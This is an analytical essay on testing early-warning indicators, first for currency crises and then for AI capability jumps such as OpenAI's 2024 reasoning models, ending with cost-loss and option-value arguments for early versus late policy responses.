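A warning system should also work on crises that its designers haven't seen. Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, asked how well models proposed before 1997 would have predicted that year's crises. For the signals approach, they set the thresholds using data only up to April 1995, because a forecaster in April 1997 would not yet have known whether a crisis would follow any later month within 24 months.

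They then combined the indicators into a single probability of a crisis and applied it to the period from May 1995. With the alarm threshold set at 25%, the system flagged 31 of the 122 months that preceded a crisis, and 52 of its 83 alarms were false. At a 50% threshold, it gave only one false alarm but flagged just 5 of the 122 months.

These results are poor but better than guessing. A crisis followed 37% of alarms at the lower threshold, compared with 24% of months without an alarm. The system also had some success in ranking countries by the severity of their crises, a task that doesn't require an exact date. The other two models that Berg and Pattillo tested gave no useful forecasts, although the designers of one had claimed that it explained most of the pattern of crises in 1994–95.

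### Using the data that forecasters had

Many economic statistics change after their first publication, as agencies receive late reports and correct mistakes. A test that uses the corrected figures relies on information that forecasters didn't have at the time.

Diebold and Rudebusch (1991), in *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, measured how much the use of revised data affects an index's apparent accuracy. The index combines several statistics that are meant to change before the American economy as a whole does. Earlier tests had used revised figures. Diebold and Rudebusch made each forecast using only the provisional and partly revised figures available at the time, and the forecasts were substantially worse. McGuckin and Ozyildirim, who worked at the Conference Board, a business research group, put the contrast more starkly, writing that the index predicted industrial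 production in tests on revised data but failed to do so in real time.

*Real‐time macroeconomic forecasting with leading indicators* (2011) later found that the index did help predict industrial production one to six months ahead between 1989 and 2009. The paper criticises a popular kind of test that combines the index as first published with final figures for past production, a combination no forecaster ever had. A fair test has to use every input as it stood on the same date.

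Boonman and colleagues tested indicators of currency crises in 15 countries from 2011 to 2017, comparing revised data with forecasts of each indicator published about a year earlier. Export growth missed 2 of the 39 pre-crisis quarters with revised data and 8 with the forecasts, which also gave slightly more false alarms. Some of this deterioration comes from errors in predicting exports a year ahead, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of revisions.

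The results of an old study can be difficult to reproduce. Edison used data from the same International Monetary Fund source as Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, but collected nearly two years apart, and identified 70 crises where they had found 72. In the original study, 13 of 14 indicators signalled before at least half of the crises, but only 7 did in the replication. Data revisions are one possible reason, but Edison also used a slightly different threshold for crises and may have treated missing values differently. A saved copy of the original data would have shown which explanation was right.

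### AI charts that begin before their publication

Two of the best-known charts of AI progress cover years before they were published. METR published its time horizon in March 2025, but its chart goes back to GPT-2, released in 2019. Epoch AI published its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, in October 2025, and it also covers earlier models. A fair hindcast therefore treats the time horizon as unavailable before March 2025 and the index as unavailable before October 2025.

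Epoch AI sets the index's scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. OpenAI released GPT-5 only in August 2025, so nobody could have calculated the index on this scale much earlier, and an alarm at 140 would have had no meaning in 2024. The calculation also uses all the data at once, so new results can shift the score of an old model whose own results haven't changed. To estimate what such an index would have shown in 2024, an analyst would have to recalculate it using only the benchmarks and scores that were public then, and set the alarm on that version's scale.

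Even a small correction to past data can also change whether an alarm appears to have gone off. METR's correction of March 2026 lowered recent time horizons by up to 20%, which is at most about six weeks of progress at one doubling every 131 days. It reduced Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon from 320 minutes (about 5.3 hours) to about 4.9 hours. An alarm set at five hours would have gone off in January, but someone who rebuilt the history from the corrected data would find that it hadn't.

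Old values are mainly available in dated copies. For example, Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures directly from METR, so an archived copy of the page could help recover the figures METR had published earlier.

In 2026, Epoch AI reviewed FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems, and addressed errors in 42% of them. Researchers should use scores on the corrected problems to date an event such as "a model solves half the problems", because those scores better measure what a model can do. They should date the warning from scores on the uncorrected problems, since those are the scores people saw in 2025.

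### When a result existed, and when people understood it

A result can exist for months before anyone publishes it, and be public for even longer before anyone works out what it means. The developer's lead time starts when the result first exists, and the public's starts at publication. The public can use only the part of its lead time that remains after people understand the result.

The public waited 113 days for METR's view that Anthropic's models of July 2026 might have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Recognizing the acceleration that Ho and colleagues date to April 2024 took longer. Many of the underlying test scores were public that year, but the group published its analysis in 2025.

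The date of understanding is the hardest to establish, because almost any old result seems meaningful once people know what followed. One way to determine this date is to look for a dated statement, made before the event, that connects the result to the event. If no such statement exists, it is fair to conclude that the result was available to the public but did not serve as a warning.

### Hindsight and memorable surprises

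In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments in which people read about historical episodes, and he told some of them how each episode had ended. Those people thought the reported ending had been more likely than did people who weren't told. They also differed from the others on which facts were relevant, and were largely unaware that knowing the ending had influenced them. Someone looking back for early signs of an AI capability also knows the outcome, and will tend to notice the clues that pointed to it and overlook those that pointed elsewhere.

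Hindsight also affects which indicators researchers test. Boonman and colleagues list this among the criticisms of warning systems for financial crises, and Berg and Pattillo warn that a search through many candidates can easily find one that fits a few crises by chance. If 20 worthless indicators each have a 50% chance of signaling before any given event, there is a 93% chance that at least one of them signals before each of three events. The best protection is to write down the rule and then test it on events that were not used to choose it.

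The choice of events can also be biased. People remember the AI advances that surprised them, and a surprise is by definition an event with little recognised warning, so a sample of famous surprises will make typical lead times look too short. It will also make false alarms look too rare, since nobody remembers the dates on which nothing happened. Edison notes that studies of currency crises usually include only countries that have had at least one crisis, though the bias should be fairly small in a large and varied sample. The bias could be worse for AI, where there are few cases and researchers mostly study capabilities that did arrive.

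Successful warnings can also distort the record. A government that sees a signal may act in time to prevent the crisis, and the signal then looks like a false alarm. Similarly, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its test results, so a study that defined the event as unrestricted release could count a useful warning as a false alarm. The record of each episode should therefore include how people responded to the signal.

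### Alarms that are still waiting for an event

Many of the alarms about AI are recent, and the events they warn of may yet happen. Berg and Pattillo dealt with this by leaving out the last 24 months of data. That works for a sample that starts in 1970, but for many AI indicators it would leave almost no data.

Counting only the alarms that an event has already followed biases the estimate toward short lead times. Suppose an indicator has given five alarms. Events followed two of them, after 4 and 10 months. Nothing has yet followed the other three, which are 6, 15 and 15 months old. The completed lead times average 7 months, which makes events seem to come quickly even though two of the alarms have gone 15 months without one.

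Survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, includes the unfinished cases for as long as they have lasted:

- At 4 months, an event has followed one of the five alarms, so the estimated chance of waiting longer than this is 4/5.
- At 10 months, the 6-month-old alarm no longer counts, because nobody knows what it will have done by then. An event follows one of the remaining three, so 2/3 of them wait longer.

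The estimated chance of waiting more than 10 months is 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%, so the estimated chance of an event within 10 months of an alarm is 47%. This figure is very rough because it is based on only five alarms. It also relies on recent alarms behaving like older ones, which they may not do if AI progress is speeding up.

### How little three successes prove

An indicator that preceded three events out of three seems reliable. But if its true hit rate were p, the chance of three successes would be p³. The 95% confidence interval extends down to the value of p at which this chance is 2.5%:

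p = 0.025^(1/3) = 0.29

The indicator may therefore catch as few as 29% of events. Ten successes out of ten would raise the lower limit to 69%, and twenty out of twenty to 83%.

As with Howe's blocked runs, a record free of false alarms is weak evidence when it is short. An indicator that gave no alarm in five periods without an event could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 52%. The two rates are unlikely to both be at their worst limits, but a perfect record on eight cases can't rule out that the indicator is no better than chance.

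The next lead time may also be shorter than any observed so far, which matters if planners treat the shortest one as the minimum they can count on. If future cases resemble past ones, the next lead time is equally likely to take any place in a ranking that includes it and the observed ones, so after three events it has a one-in-four chance of being the shortest. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 19 events.

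All these figures assume independent cases, and related cases provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. The 39 quarters in the study by Boonman and colleagues come from the run-up to only nine crises, three of which began in the same quarter of 2015. In AI, one new training method can raise scores on a dozen benchmarks within months, and those increases are closer to one independent observation than to twelve.

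Pooling different kinds of case, as Farmer and Lafond did with 53 technologies, makes the sample larger but works only if the cases behave alike. Reinhart and colleagues found that the ranking of their indicators barely changed when they expanded the sample from 20 countries to 25. This is mildly encouraging, although most of the data were the same in both samples. Their results also show a limit to pooling, because the ratio of money in circulation to foreign reserves was one of the better indicators of currency crises but was of little use for banking crises. An indicator that has given good warning of AI's progress in programming could similarly give little warning of its progress in biology.

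## What the indicators showed before the reasoning models of 2024

The arrival of reasoning models is a good test case for this procedure because it changed how AI systems improve and has a clear date. A reasoning model is a language model trained to produce a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released its first, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. Researchers had already published many of the ideas behind it, some of them years earlier. Those papers and the indicators people were already watching may have been usable as warnings.

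### What changed in September 2024

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes two sources of improvement. The first was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. The model learned to break hard problems into steps, correct its mistakes and try another approach when the first one failed. The second was longer reasoning before answering, which improved the model's performance. Developers had mostly improved models by using more compute in training, and now they could also use more compute on each answer. In OpenAI's charts, accuracy on a mathematics exam rose smoothly with the logarithm of each kind of compute.

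The table compares o1-preview with OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o and the full version of o1, which OpenAI had not yet released. AIME is an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, and GPQA Diamond is a set of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The last column, calculated from the scores, gives the gain from GPT-4o to o1-preview in log-odds, the measure used earlier for forecast errors.

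| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | Gain to o1-preview, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% | 2.1 |
| MATH | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% | 1.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% | 1.0 |
| MMLU | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% | 0.5 |

The gains varied by subject, even within one test. On GPQA Diamond, o1-preview beat GPT-4o by 30 percentage points in physics and by 4 in biology. People who compared the two models' answers preferred o1-preview by a wide margin for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks. A useful warning would therefore have had to name mathematics and programming, because a warning of a jump in general ability would have been partly wrong.

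### Ideas that were public beforehand

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) gave an early sign that search could substitute for training. Jones trained about 200 models to play Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The models used AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns by playing against itself and searches through possible moves before each turn. On a 9 × 9 board, a model with ten times as much training compute could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. Jones was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. The paper suggested that this was because a search has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to prepare the model for every position.

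*STaR* (2022) describes a way for language models to learn from their own reasoning. A model wrote out its reasoning for many problems. When it got one wrong, the researchers gave it the correct answer and asked it for reasoning that led to that answer. They then trained the model on the reasoning that ended in correct answers, and repeated the process. Results improved on symbolic problems and problems in ordinary language. The method worked only if the model could already solve some of the problems, and GPT-2 was too weak to get started even on arithmetic.

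Villalobos and Atkinson gave the clearest forecast of the new trade-off in *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), a report for Epoch AI. They estimated that, on most language tasks, using 10 to 100 times as much compute per answer could substitute for about a tenfold increase in training compute. Where software can easily check answers, as in programming, using 100,000 to a million times as much compute per answer could substitute for a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase. They concluded that GPT-4 could already perform like a model larger than any in existence, at least on some tasks. But they had no estimate for the technique closest to o1's, chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning.

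Later data support their main estimate. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares models that reach the same score on GPQA Diamond. A model trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million tokens at answer time, about 14 times the 111,300 that the larger model needed.

Villalobos and Atkinson were less accurate about who would get the benefit. They expected that the versions that think longest would not be available at scale because companies have to keep running costs low. But OpenAI put o1-preview into ChatGPT on the day it announced the model. The cost argument does fit the most expensive uses, such as generating 1,000 attempts at each AIME problem and choosing the best, which raised o1's score from 74% to 93%.

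In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (December 2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed techniques that improve a model after its main training. They converted each gain into the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect, which was more than fivefold for most of the techniques.

The last of these papers, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024), appeared weeks before o1-preview. In it, Snell, Lee and colleagues found that the best way to spend compute on an answer depends on how hard the question is. By choosing the method for each question, they got the same benefit with less than a quarter of the compute. On problems that a small model could sometimes solve, extra compute at answer time let it beat a model 14 times larger.

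| Published | Work | Notice before o1-preview | What it specified | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Jones | 41 months | An exchange rate between training and search | Whether the rate holds outside Hex |
| March 2022 | *STaR* | 30 months | A way to train language models on their own reasoning | How much stronger models would gain |
| July 2023 | Villalobos and Atkinson | 13½ months | Exchange rates for language tasks | The gain from chain of thought |
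| December 2023 | Davidson and colleagues | 9 months | Gains worth 5 to over 20 times the training compute | Which technique would matter most |
| August 2024 | Snell and colleagues | 1 month | A small model beating one 14 times larger | Problems the small model can never solve |

The table covers published research, so it leaves out press rumours about OpenAI's unreleased work. The later entries are more specific about language models, but the main findings of all five include no date. By the standard used earlier for false alarms, nobody could have proved any of them wrong as a warning.

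Most of the uncertainty was about whether the ideas would work in a general language model. AlphaZero already combined reinforcement learning with search, and Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* describes applying that combination to language models as a "holy grail" for many leading developers. Specialists recognised the approach immediately. In *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"* (van Doorn, Topaz and Rute, 2024), an online discussion on release day, Rute remarked within minutes of seeing the announcement that the approach resembled methods that worked for proving mathematical theorems by computer.

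Knowing how reasoning models would be built still wouldn't have let a forecaster predict when they would arrive. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025), published four months after o1-preview, found no universal law for how performance grows with compute at answer time. The methods for using that compute work in different ways, and their results depend on how difficult the question is and how reliably the answer can be checked.

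### Counting the false alarms

Davidson and colleagues' review of techniques is a better starting point than a list of papers that led up to o1-preview, because they compiled it before anyone outside OpenAI could know the outcome. Such a list includes only ideas that worked, so it contains no false alarms. Davidson and colleagues sorted the techniques into five types: tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding (software that organises a model's work), solution selection and data generation.

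An observer in December 2023 could have treated each of the five types of technique as an alarm for a jump within 12 months, because most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. On a strict count, one of the five alarms would have been correct: data generation, which is the closest match to what followed if it includes training a model on its own reasoning. A generous count would raise the total to three by adding prompting, because researchers were already asking models to reason step by step, and solution selection, because OpenAI used it to raise o1's scores.

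The strict count has a 95% confidence interval from 0.5% to 72%, so the rule could be nearly useless or quite good. The count also depends on what qualifies as a comparable jump. Models without the new training stayed on a slower trend in Epoch AI's later analysis, which suggests that the other techniques did not produce such a jump by themselves. But a general index can miss gains from tools and scaffolding, which depend on the software around the model.

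An observer might have done as well without any indicator. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay written soon after OpenAI announced o3, counts "arguably" one major breakthrough in the roughly two years from GPT-4 to o3. If breakthroughs arrive at random at that rate, the chance of one in a given year is about 39%, which lies between the success rates of the two counts above. But this base rate comes from a single event, the same one the alarms are supposed to predict.

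Some signals were misleading. Months after o1-preview came out, the same essay mentions a recent flurry of articles claiming that AI had "hit a wall". It also seriously considers a slow scenario in which the new models improve only on tidy problems with clear answers. Informed people were still arguing about what had changed when the public had already been using the new models for some time.

### The standing indicators

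To avoid hindsight, the fairest test uses rules that other people set for other purposes. Government thresholds for training compute come closest.

OpenAI's GPT-4 had probably passed the European threshold of 10²⁵ training operations 18 months before o1-preview. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates its training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, with a 90% interval from 0.8 to 4.4 × 10²⁵. The estimates for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are also above the threshold. A rule based on this threshold would therefore have flagged nearly every leading model, whether or not the model reasoned in a new way. A rule based on the American threshold of 10²⁶ would have flagged none of the models from before September 2024 for which Epoch gives an estimate.

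The growth of training compute gave no warning either. By these estimates, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest models in the summer of 2024, used about 1.3 times as much training compute as GPT-4. Someone watching only that trend would have expected slow progress.

Benchmark trends take more work to reconstruct because neither Epoch's index nor METR's time horizon existed yet. The table shows what both measures would have shown, calculated from Epoch's later scores. The middle row ends with the last record before o1-preview, which was Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024 on Epoch's index and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June on METR's time horizon.

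| Period | Epoch's index, points a year | METR's horizon, days per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Up to GPT-4, March 2023 | 7.2 (from GPT-3.5) | 198 (from GPT-3) |
| GPT-4 to the last record before o1-preview | 5.4 | 258 |
| That record to GPT-5, August 2025 | 14.7 | 143 |

Both measures were growing more slowly than before, so a rule that looked for acceleration would not have raised an alarm. The slowdown may not be real, because Epoch's 95% range for GPT-4's index score alone runs from 114.6 to 132.7. That uncertainty doesn't change the result for the rule, since the data showed no speed-up.

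Even o1-preview looked ordinary on these measures. Its index score was 135.2, close to the 134.8 expected from extending Epoch's old trend of 8.3 points a year from Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its time horizon was 22 minutes, up from 19 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first clear departure was the full o1 in December 2024, which scored 142.3, compared with 137.0 on the same trend. Because an average over many tests conceals a gain concentrated in a few, someone with today's index would have noticed the change about three months after o1-preview, although OpenAI's AIME scores had shown a large jump the day o1-preview was released.

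Public reviews of benchmarks were slower still. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, a yearly survey of the field, has a chapter on technical performance that covers language, coding, reasoning and autonomous agents. It appeared in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and reviewed advances made in 2023. Such a report can show the level that new models have to beat, but it can describe results only after they appear.

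The AI experts in the 2022 tournament correctly predicted strong progress on MATH, but their forecasts were well below the 94.8% that OpenAI eventually reported for o1. A planner could not have learned from those forecasts that a new kind of training was coming.

Tests before release were the most specific indicator, but they gave the public no notice of o1-preview because OpenAI published the results with the model. *OpenAI o1* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), a post written on the day of release, quotes METR's finding that it "could not confidently upper-bound the capabilities of the models" while it had access. A result like that could have counted as an alarm under the precautionary rule that developers now use.

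The same announcement gave much better notice of the next model, the full o1. It included scores for that model, which Epoch dates to 17 December 2024, so readers had about three months' warning of a model that would solve roughly three-quarters of AIME problems. OpenAI could publish those scores only because it already had an early version. People inside the company may have had useful warning well before September from the smooth curves of accuracy against compute.

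### Was there a break?

So far, this section has treated the event as a product release. If the event is instead a lasting change in the pace of progress, its date is less certain and may be earlier than the release of o1-preview.

Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the best index score over time. The slope rose from 8.34 to 15.46 points a year, with the best-fitting break on 8 April 2024, five months before the release of o1-preview. The 90% interval for the break runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, so it also ends before the release. A forum analysis that fitted two lines to METR's time horizons found breaks in March and April 2024, depending on the success rate used. Epoch's fit to METR's data put the break in October 2024, with a smaller acceleration of 40%.

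An early break date does not prove that the acceleration began before reasoning models. Epoch required its two lines to meet, so the fit could not include a sudden jump. Suppose the index jumped on 12 September and then followed the steeper line. Extending that line backwards, it meets the old one earlier than the jump by:

years before the jump = size of the jump ÷ (new slope − old slope)

The slopes differ by 7.12 points a year, so a jump of 3.1 points on 12 September would make the lines meet 157 days earlier, on 8 April. The real fit also depends on how the scores are spread around the lines, but the calculation shows how a change in September could produce a break in April. The best index score rose by 4.1 points on 12 September, when OpenAI released o1-preview and a smaller model, o1-mini, which scored slightly higher.

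The best score barely rose in the year after GPT-4, from 125.8 to 126.6, but then reached 132.3 by the end of May 2024 without any reasoning model. This could have been the start of a faster trend or a return to the old one after a slow year. There are too few record-setting models to tell which.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a method that allows for a jump. It fitted eight types of curve to early data on four measures and checked how well each predicted later results, mainly up to six months ahead. For the index, METR's horizons and a set of mathematics tests, separate straight lines for reasoning and other models predicted best. In these fits, reasoning models had a one-off gain and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Several curves that accelerate gradually also predicted well. If one of those is correct, there was no particular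 date when the pace changed, so an indicator's lead time can't be measured.

The best-performing method would not have helped in August 2024, because it depends on knowing which models belong to the new group and how fast that group is improving, and the public had no models from the group to measure.

A critic has suggested that the mix of tasks creates a similar artefact in both main measures. New benchmarks from 2024 onwards concentrated on mathematics, programming and multi-step problems, and they separate strong models from weaker ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. Adding them could make a general index give more weight to the skills that reasoning models are best at. The type of task also changes within METR's set, where the easiest quarter consists mostly of very short actions and the rest mostly of longer tasks.

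Suppose a long task consists of ten short actions that must all succeed. If a model's success rate on each action rises from 80% to 90%, its score on short tasks rises by 10 percentage points, while its score on long tasks rises from 11% to 35%. Steady improvement would therefore look faster once models moved on to long tasks. Epoch AI notes that when it launched the index, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's horizon. Because the two measures are so closely related, they provide less independent confirmation than they seem to, whichever explanation is right.

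Epoch's fourth measure, a programming test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and doesn't let them use outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on this kind of work. The critic's explanation also fits, because adding newer tests can't create an apparent acceleration in the results of a single, unchanging test. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real acceleration.

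The artefact can't explain the jump on AIME, because GPT-4o and o1-preview faced the same questions. It could explain part of the apparent change in long-run pace, because measuring that pace depends on joining results from different tests. The evidence is therefore strong for a sudden gain in mathematics and programming, but considerably weaker for the claim that AI in general began to improve twice as fast. Epoch also cautions that the three measures on which it found acceleration concentrate on work that computers can check.

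### How far one case goes

On 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with open weights. It scored 139.3 on Epoch's index, above o1-preview, and had a time horizon of 27 minutes. Someone worried about models that anyone can download would measure lead times to this date instead, which adds about four months to each one in the table of papers. The lead time for the paper by Snell and colleagues rises from one month to five.

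Davidson and colleagues had warned that many kinds of developer might be able to improve models after training, which would make such gains hard to govern. DeepSeek-R1 supports this warning. Epoch estimates its total training compute at 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fifth of GPT-4's. That is below the European threshold, which almost every leading model in 2024 exceeded, yet R1 spread the new method more widely than any other model.

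Published research gave earlier notice of this event than any trend in the standing measures. That might be typical of new methods, which researchers usually have to try on a small scale first. But one episode can't show how often research of this kind leads to a jump. If a type of indicator preceded one event out of one, the 95% confidence interval for its hit rate extends down to 2.5%.

Planners also could not apply the range of lead times, 1 to 41 months, to the next new method, because it reflects only how far back people have traced this one so far. A more determined search would probably find older precursors and lengthen the range. A fairer estimate would start from a list like Davidson and colleagues' and follow every technique on it for a fixed period, including those that everyone later forgets.

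## The value of an early vague warning against a late precise one

Published research provided up to 41 months' notice of the ideas behind OpenAI's first reasoning model, but no date. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra left much less doubt about the danger but gave the public 27 days' notice. Whether the early or the late warning is worth more depends on the burden of responding and how much harm a response can still prevent when it begins.

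### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists have used a simple model for such choices since the early twentieth century. As Richardson explains in *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from a European weather forecasting centre, someone can pay a cost C to protect against an event, or do nothing and lose L if it happens. If the event has probability p, doing nothing loses pL on average. It is therefore worth acting when:

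p > C ÷ L

Studies that Richardson cites put this ratio at 0.125 for gritting roads in winter and between 0.02 and 0.05 for orchard owners. A road authority should therefore send out its lorries when the chance of ice reaches 12.5%, while an orchard owner should act on a much weaker warning. A forecast's value also depends on the user's ratio. One five-day rain forecast gave about 40% of the benefit of a perfect forecast to users with a ratio of about 0.3, but no benefit to users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6.

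The model assumes that people can put a number on every consequence and care only about their average expense over many decisions. Neither assumption fits a catastrophe that could happen only once.

### When a late response prevents less

In Richardson's version, protection prevents the whole loss. A response to a new AI capability may prevent only part of it, and a smaller part if it starts late. If e is the share of the loss that a response can still prevent, the rule becomes:

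p > C ÷ (e × L)

Suppose an event has a 10% probability and would cause a loss of 100. An early signal comes before 80% of events, but also appears in 30% of cases where no event follows. Acting on it costs 5 and prevents 80% of the loss. A late signal comes before 90% of events and appears in 2% of cases where no event follows. Acting on it also costs 5, but prevents 30% of the loss.

Early action is then worthwhile if the probability of the event is above 6.25%, and late action if it is above 16.7%. The early signal raises this probability to 23% and the late signal raises it to 83%, both well above their thresholds.

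| | No warning | Early signal | Late signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost of acting | 0 | 35% × 5 = 1.75 | 10.8% × 5 = 0.54 |
| Loss that remains despite action | 0 | 8% × 20 = 1.60 | 9% × 70 = 6.30 |
| Loss from events without a signal | 10% × 100 = 10 | 2% × 100 = 2.00 | 1% × 100 = 1.00 |
| Expected total cost | 10 | 5.35 | 7.84 |

The early signal gives the better result even though it is the worse forecast. If both responses prevented the whole loss, the late signal would do better, with a total of 1.54 against 3.75 for the early one. It loses that advantage only because less of the harm can still be prevented when it arrives.

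However, this comparison overstates the value of the early signal. The starting probability of 10% already exceeds 6.25%, so the planner should take early action even without a signal. Always doing so costs 7 on average, and the early signal saves 1.65 compared with this policy, which is the best one without a signal. The saving comes from skipping early action when the signal doesn't appear, because the probability of the event then falls to about 3%, below 6.25%.

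The result also depends on early action being cheap. If late action still costs 5, the late signal is better once early action costs more than about 12. Extra staff for a testing institute might cost less than that, while halting AI development for a year might cost far more.

### Preparing first and acting later

A planner can use both signals. Suppose the early signal prompts a preparation that costs 1 and makes late action 80% effective. If the two signals' errors are independent, the total falls to 4.59: 0.35 for preparation, 0.54 for late action and 3.70 in remaining losses. Without independence the total changes little, staying between 4.19 and 4.69 depending on how often both signals miss the same events.

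| Policy | Expected total cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 |
| Act on the late signal | 7.84 |
| Always take early action | 7 |
| Act on the early signal | 5.35 |
| Act on the early signal, with the late one as a back-up | 4.96 |
| Prepare on the early signal, act on the late one | 4.59 |
| Always prepare, act on the late signal | 4.34 |

At this preparation cost, the planner's best option is to prepare without waiting for any signal. Once the cost exceeds about 1.4, waiting for the early signal is better. Above about 2, the better option is to take full early action on the early signal and keep the late one as a back-up.

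In the Institute for Progress's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that the government give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safer work if automated AI research crosses a danger threshold. They say this plan will be impossible to carry out without preparation now.

They also require each recommendation to have low costs or clear benefits even if the risks prove unlikely. Their recommendations include giving the government more insight into automated research and developing ways to verify international agreements. Nobody has measured whether such steps would help a later response as much as the preparation in the illustration.

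### The value of keeping a choice open

In economics, "option value" is the benefit of postponing an irreversible decision until more is known. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced the idea, and *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restated it with a choice over two periods. A landowner can develop a valley in the first period, or leave it alone and decide again in the second. Development is permanent, and by the second period the landowner will know what each use is worth.

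Let D be the valley's second-period value if developed and P its value if preserved. Then:

option value = average of max(D, P) − max(average of D, average of P)

In an invented example, the valley's second-period value is 50 if developed (D) and equally likely to be 100 or 20 if preserved (P). Someone who must settle the second period now will choose preservation, which is worth 60 on average. Someone who can wait to learn P will preserve the valley if P is 100 and develop it if P is 20. This is worth 75 on average, so the option value is 15. Developing now is worthwhile only if it brings at least 25 more in the first period than preservation would. A landowner who ignored the chance to learn would develop for a first-period gain of only 10.

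Option value can't be negative, because the landowner can ignore the new information. It doesn't depend on risk aversion, but it does require the landowner to learn something by waiting and still be able to act on it.

The AI illustration shows why the second requirement matters. Once the early signal has appeared, acting immediately leads to an average loss of 9.6. Waiting for the late signal without preparing leads to an average loss of 17.8, because most of the harm will be unavoidable by then. Preparing and then waiting reduces the average loss to 8.5, because preparation keeps a later response effective.

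Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information would arrive with time, whatever the landowner decided, as Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value*. That is only partly true of AI. Researchers can study existing models during a pause, but they can't test a model that nobody has built, and people learn about some kinds of misuse only after a release.

### Irreversible harm and irreversible policy

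Option value can favor acting early or waiting, depending on which decision is harder to undo. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes two opposing effects. A government should cut pollution earlier than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would suggest if the damage is permanent, and later if the policy requires spending that nobody can recover.

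Pindyck calculates how much longer in a model where the damage from each unit of pollution changes unpredictably over time and the whole cost of the policy is unrecoverable. Uncertainty multiplies the level of damage that justifies the policy by γ ÷ (γ − 1). If damage has no upward or downward trend, then:

γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2r ÷ σ²)

Here r is the discount rate and σ is the yearly volatility of the damage. With a discount rate of 4% and a volatility of 20%, γ is 2, so damage must reach twice the usual level before the government should act. With a volatility of 10%, γ is about 1.4.

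When both the policy's costs and the damage it would prevent are irreversible, it isn't always clear whether to act early. Pindyck cites a model by Charles Kolstad in which uncertainty calls for lower emissions at first if the policy has no unrecoverable costs. If it does have such costs, uncertainty could call for either higher or lower emissions. Sims notes in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that the effect of unrecoverable policy costs is often the larger one, but reconsiders this for damage that begins at an avoidable tipping point. The feared loss of control of AI is more like that case than like slowly accumulating pollution.

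A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, while a law against publishing them is easier to reverse, at least in principle. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, worry that government powers to restrict publication would last and grow. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they point out that the American government once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations eventually undid the restrictions, which shows that governments can reverse such policies, though it may take a long fight.

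A permanent restriction could change the result of the illustration. If the restriction costs 15 instead of 5 because the government never lifts it, acting on the early signal costs 8.85 on average, which is worse than waiting for the late one.

### The dispute over incomplete evidence

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the choice governments face an "evidence dilemma". Measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or make prevention impossible. The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), adds that early action can entrench measures that don't work, but it makes no policy recommendations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposes ways to produce the missing evidence, including public disclosure by developers, access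 for outside researchers and incident reporting.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 conversation, Cotra and Narayanan disagree mainly about how much warning there will be. Narayanan expects dangerous abilities to develop gradually enough for people to notice, provided they measure the right things. He also thinks that trying to keep the world out of a dangerous state can make it more fragile. If weak models spread first, people can build defences and improve them as models get stronger, but if a restriction holds for years and then fails, the first model they have to defend against will be very strong.

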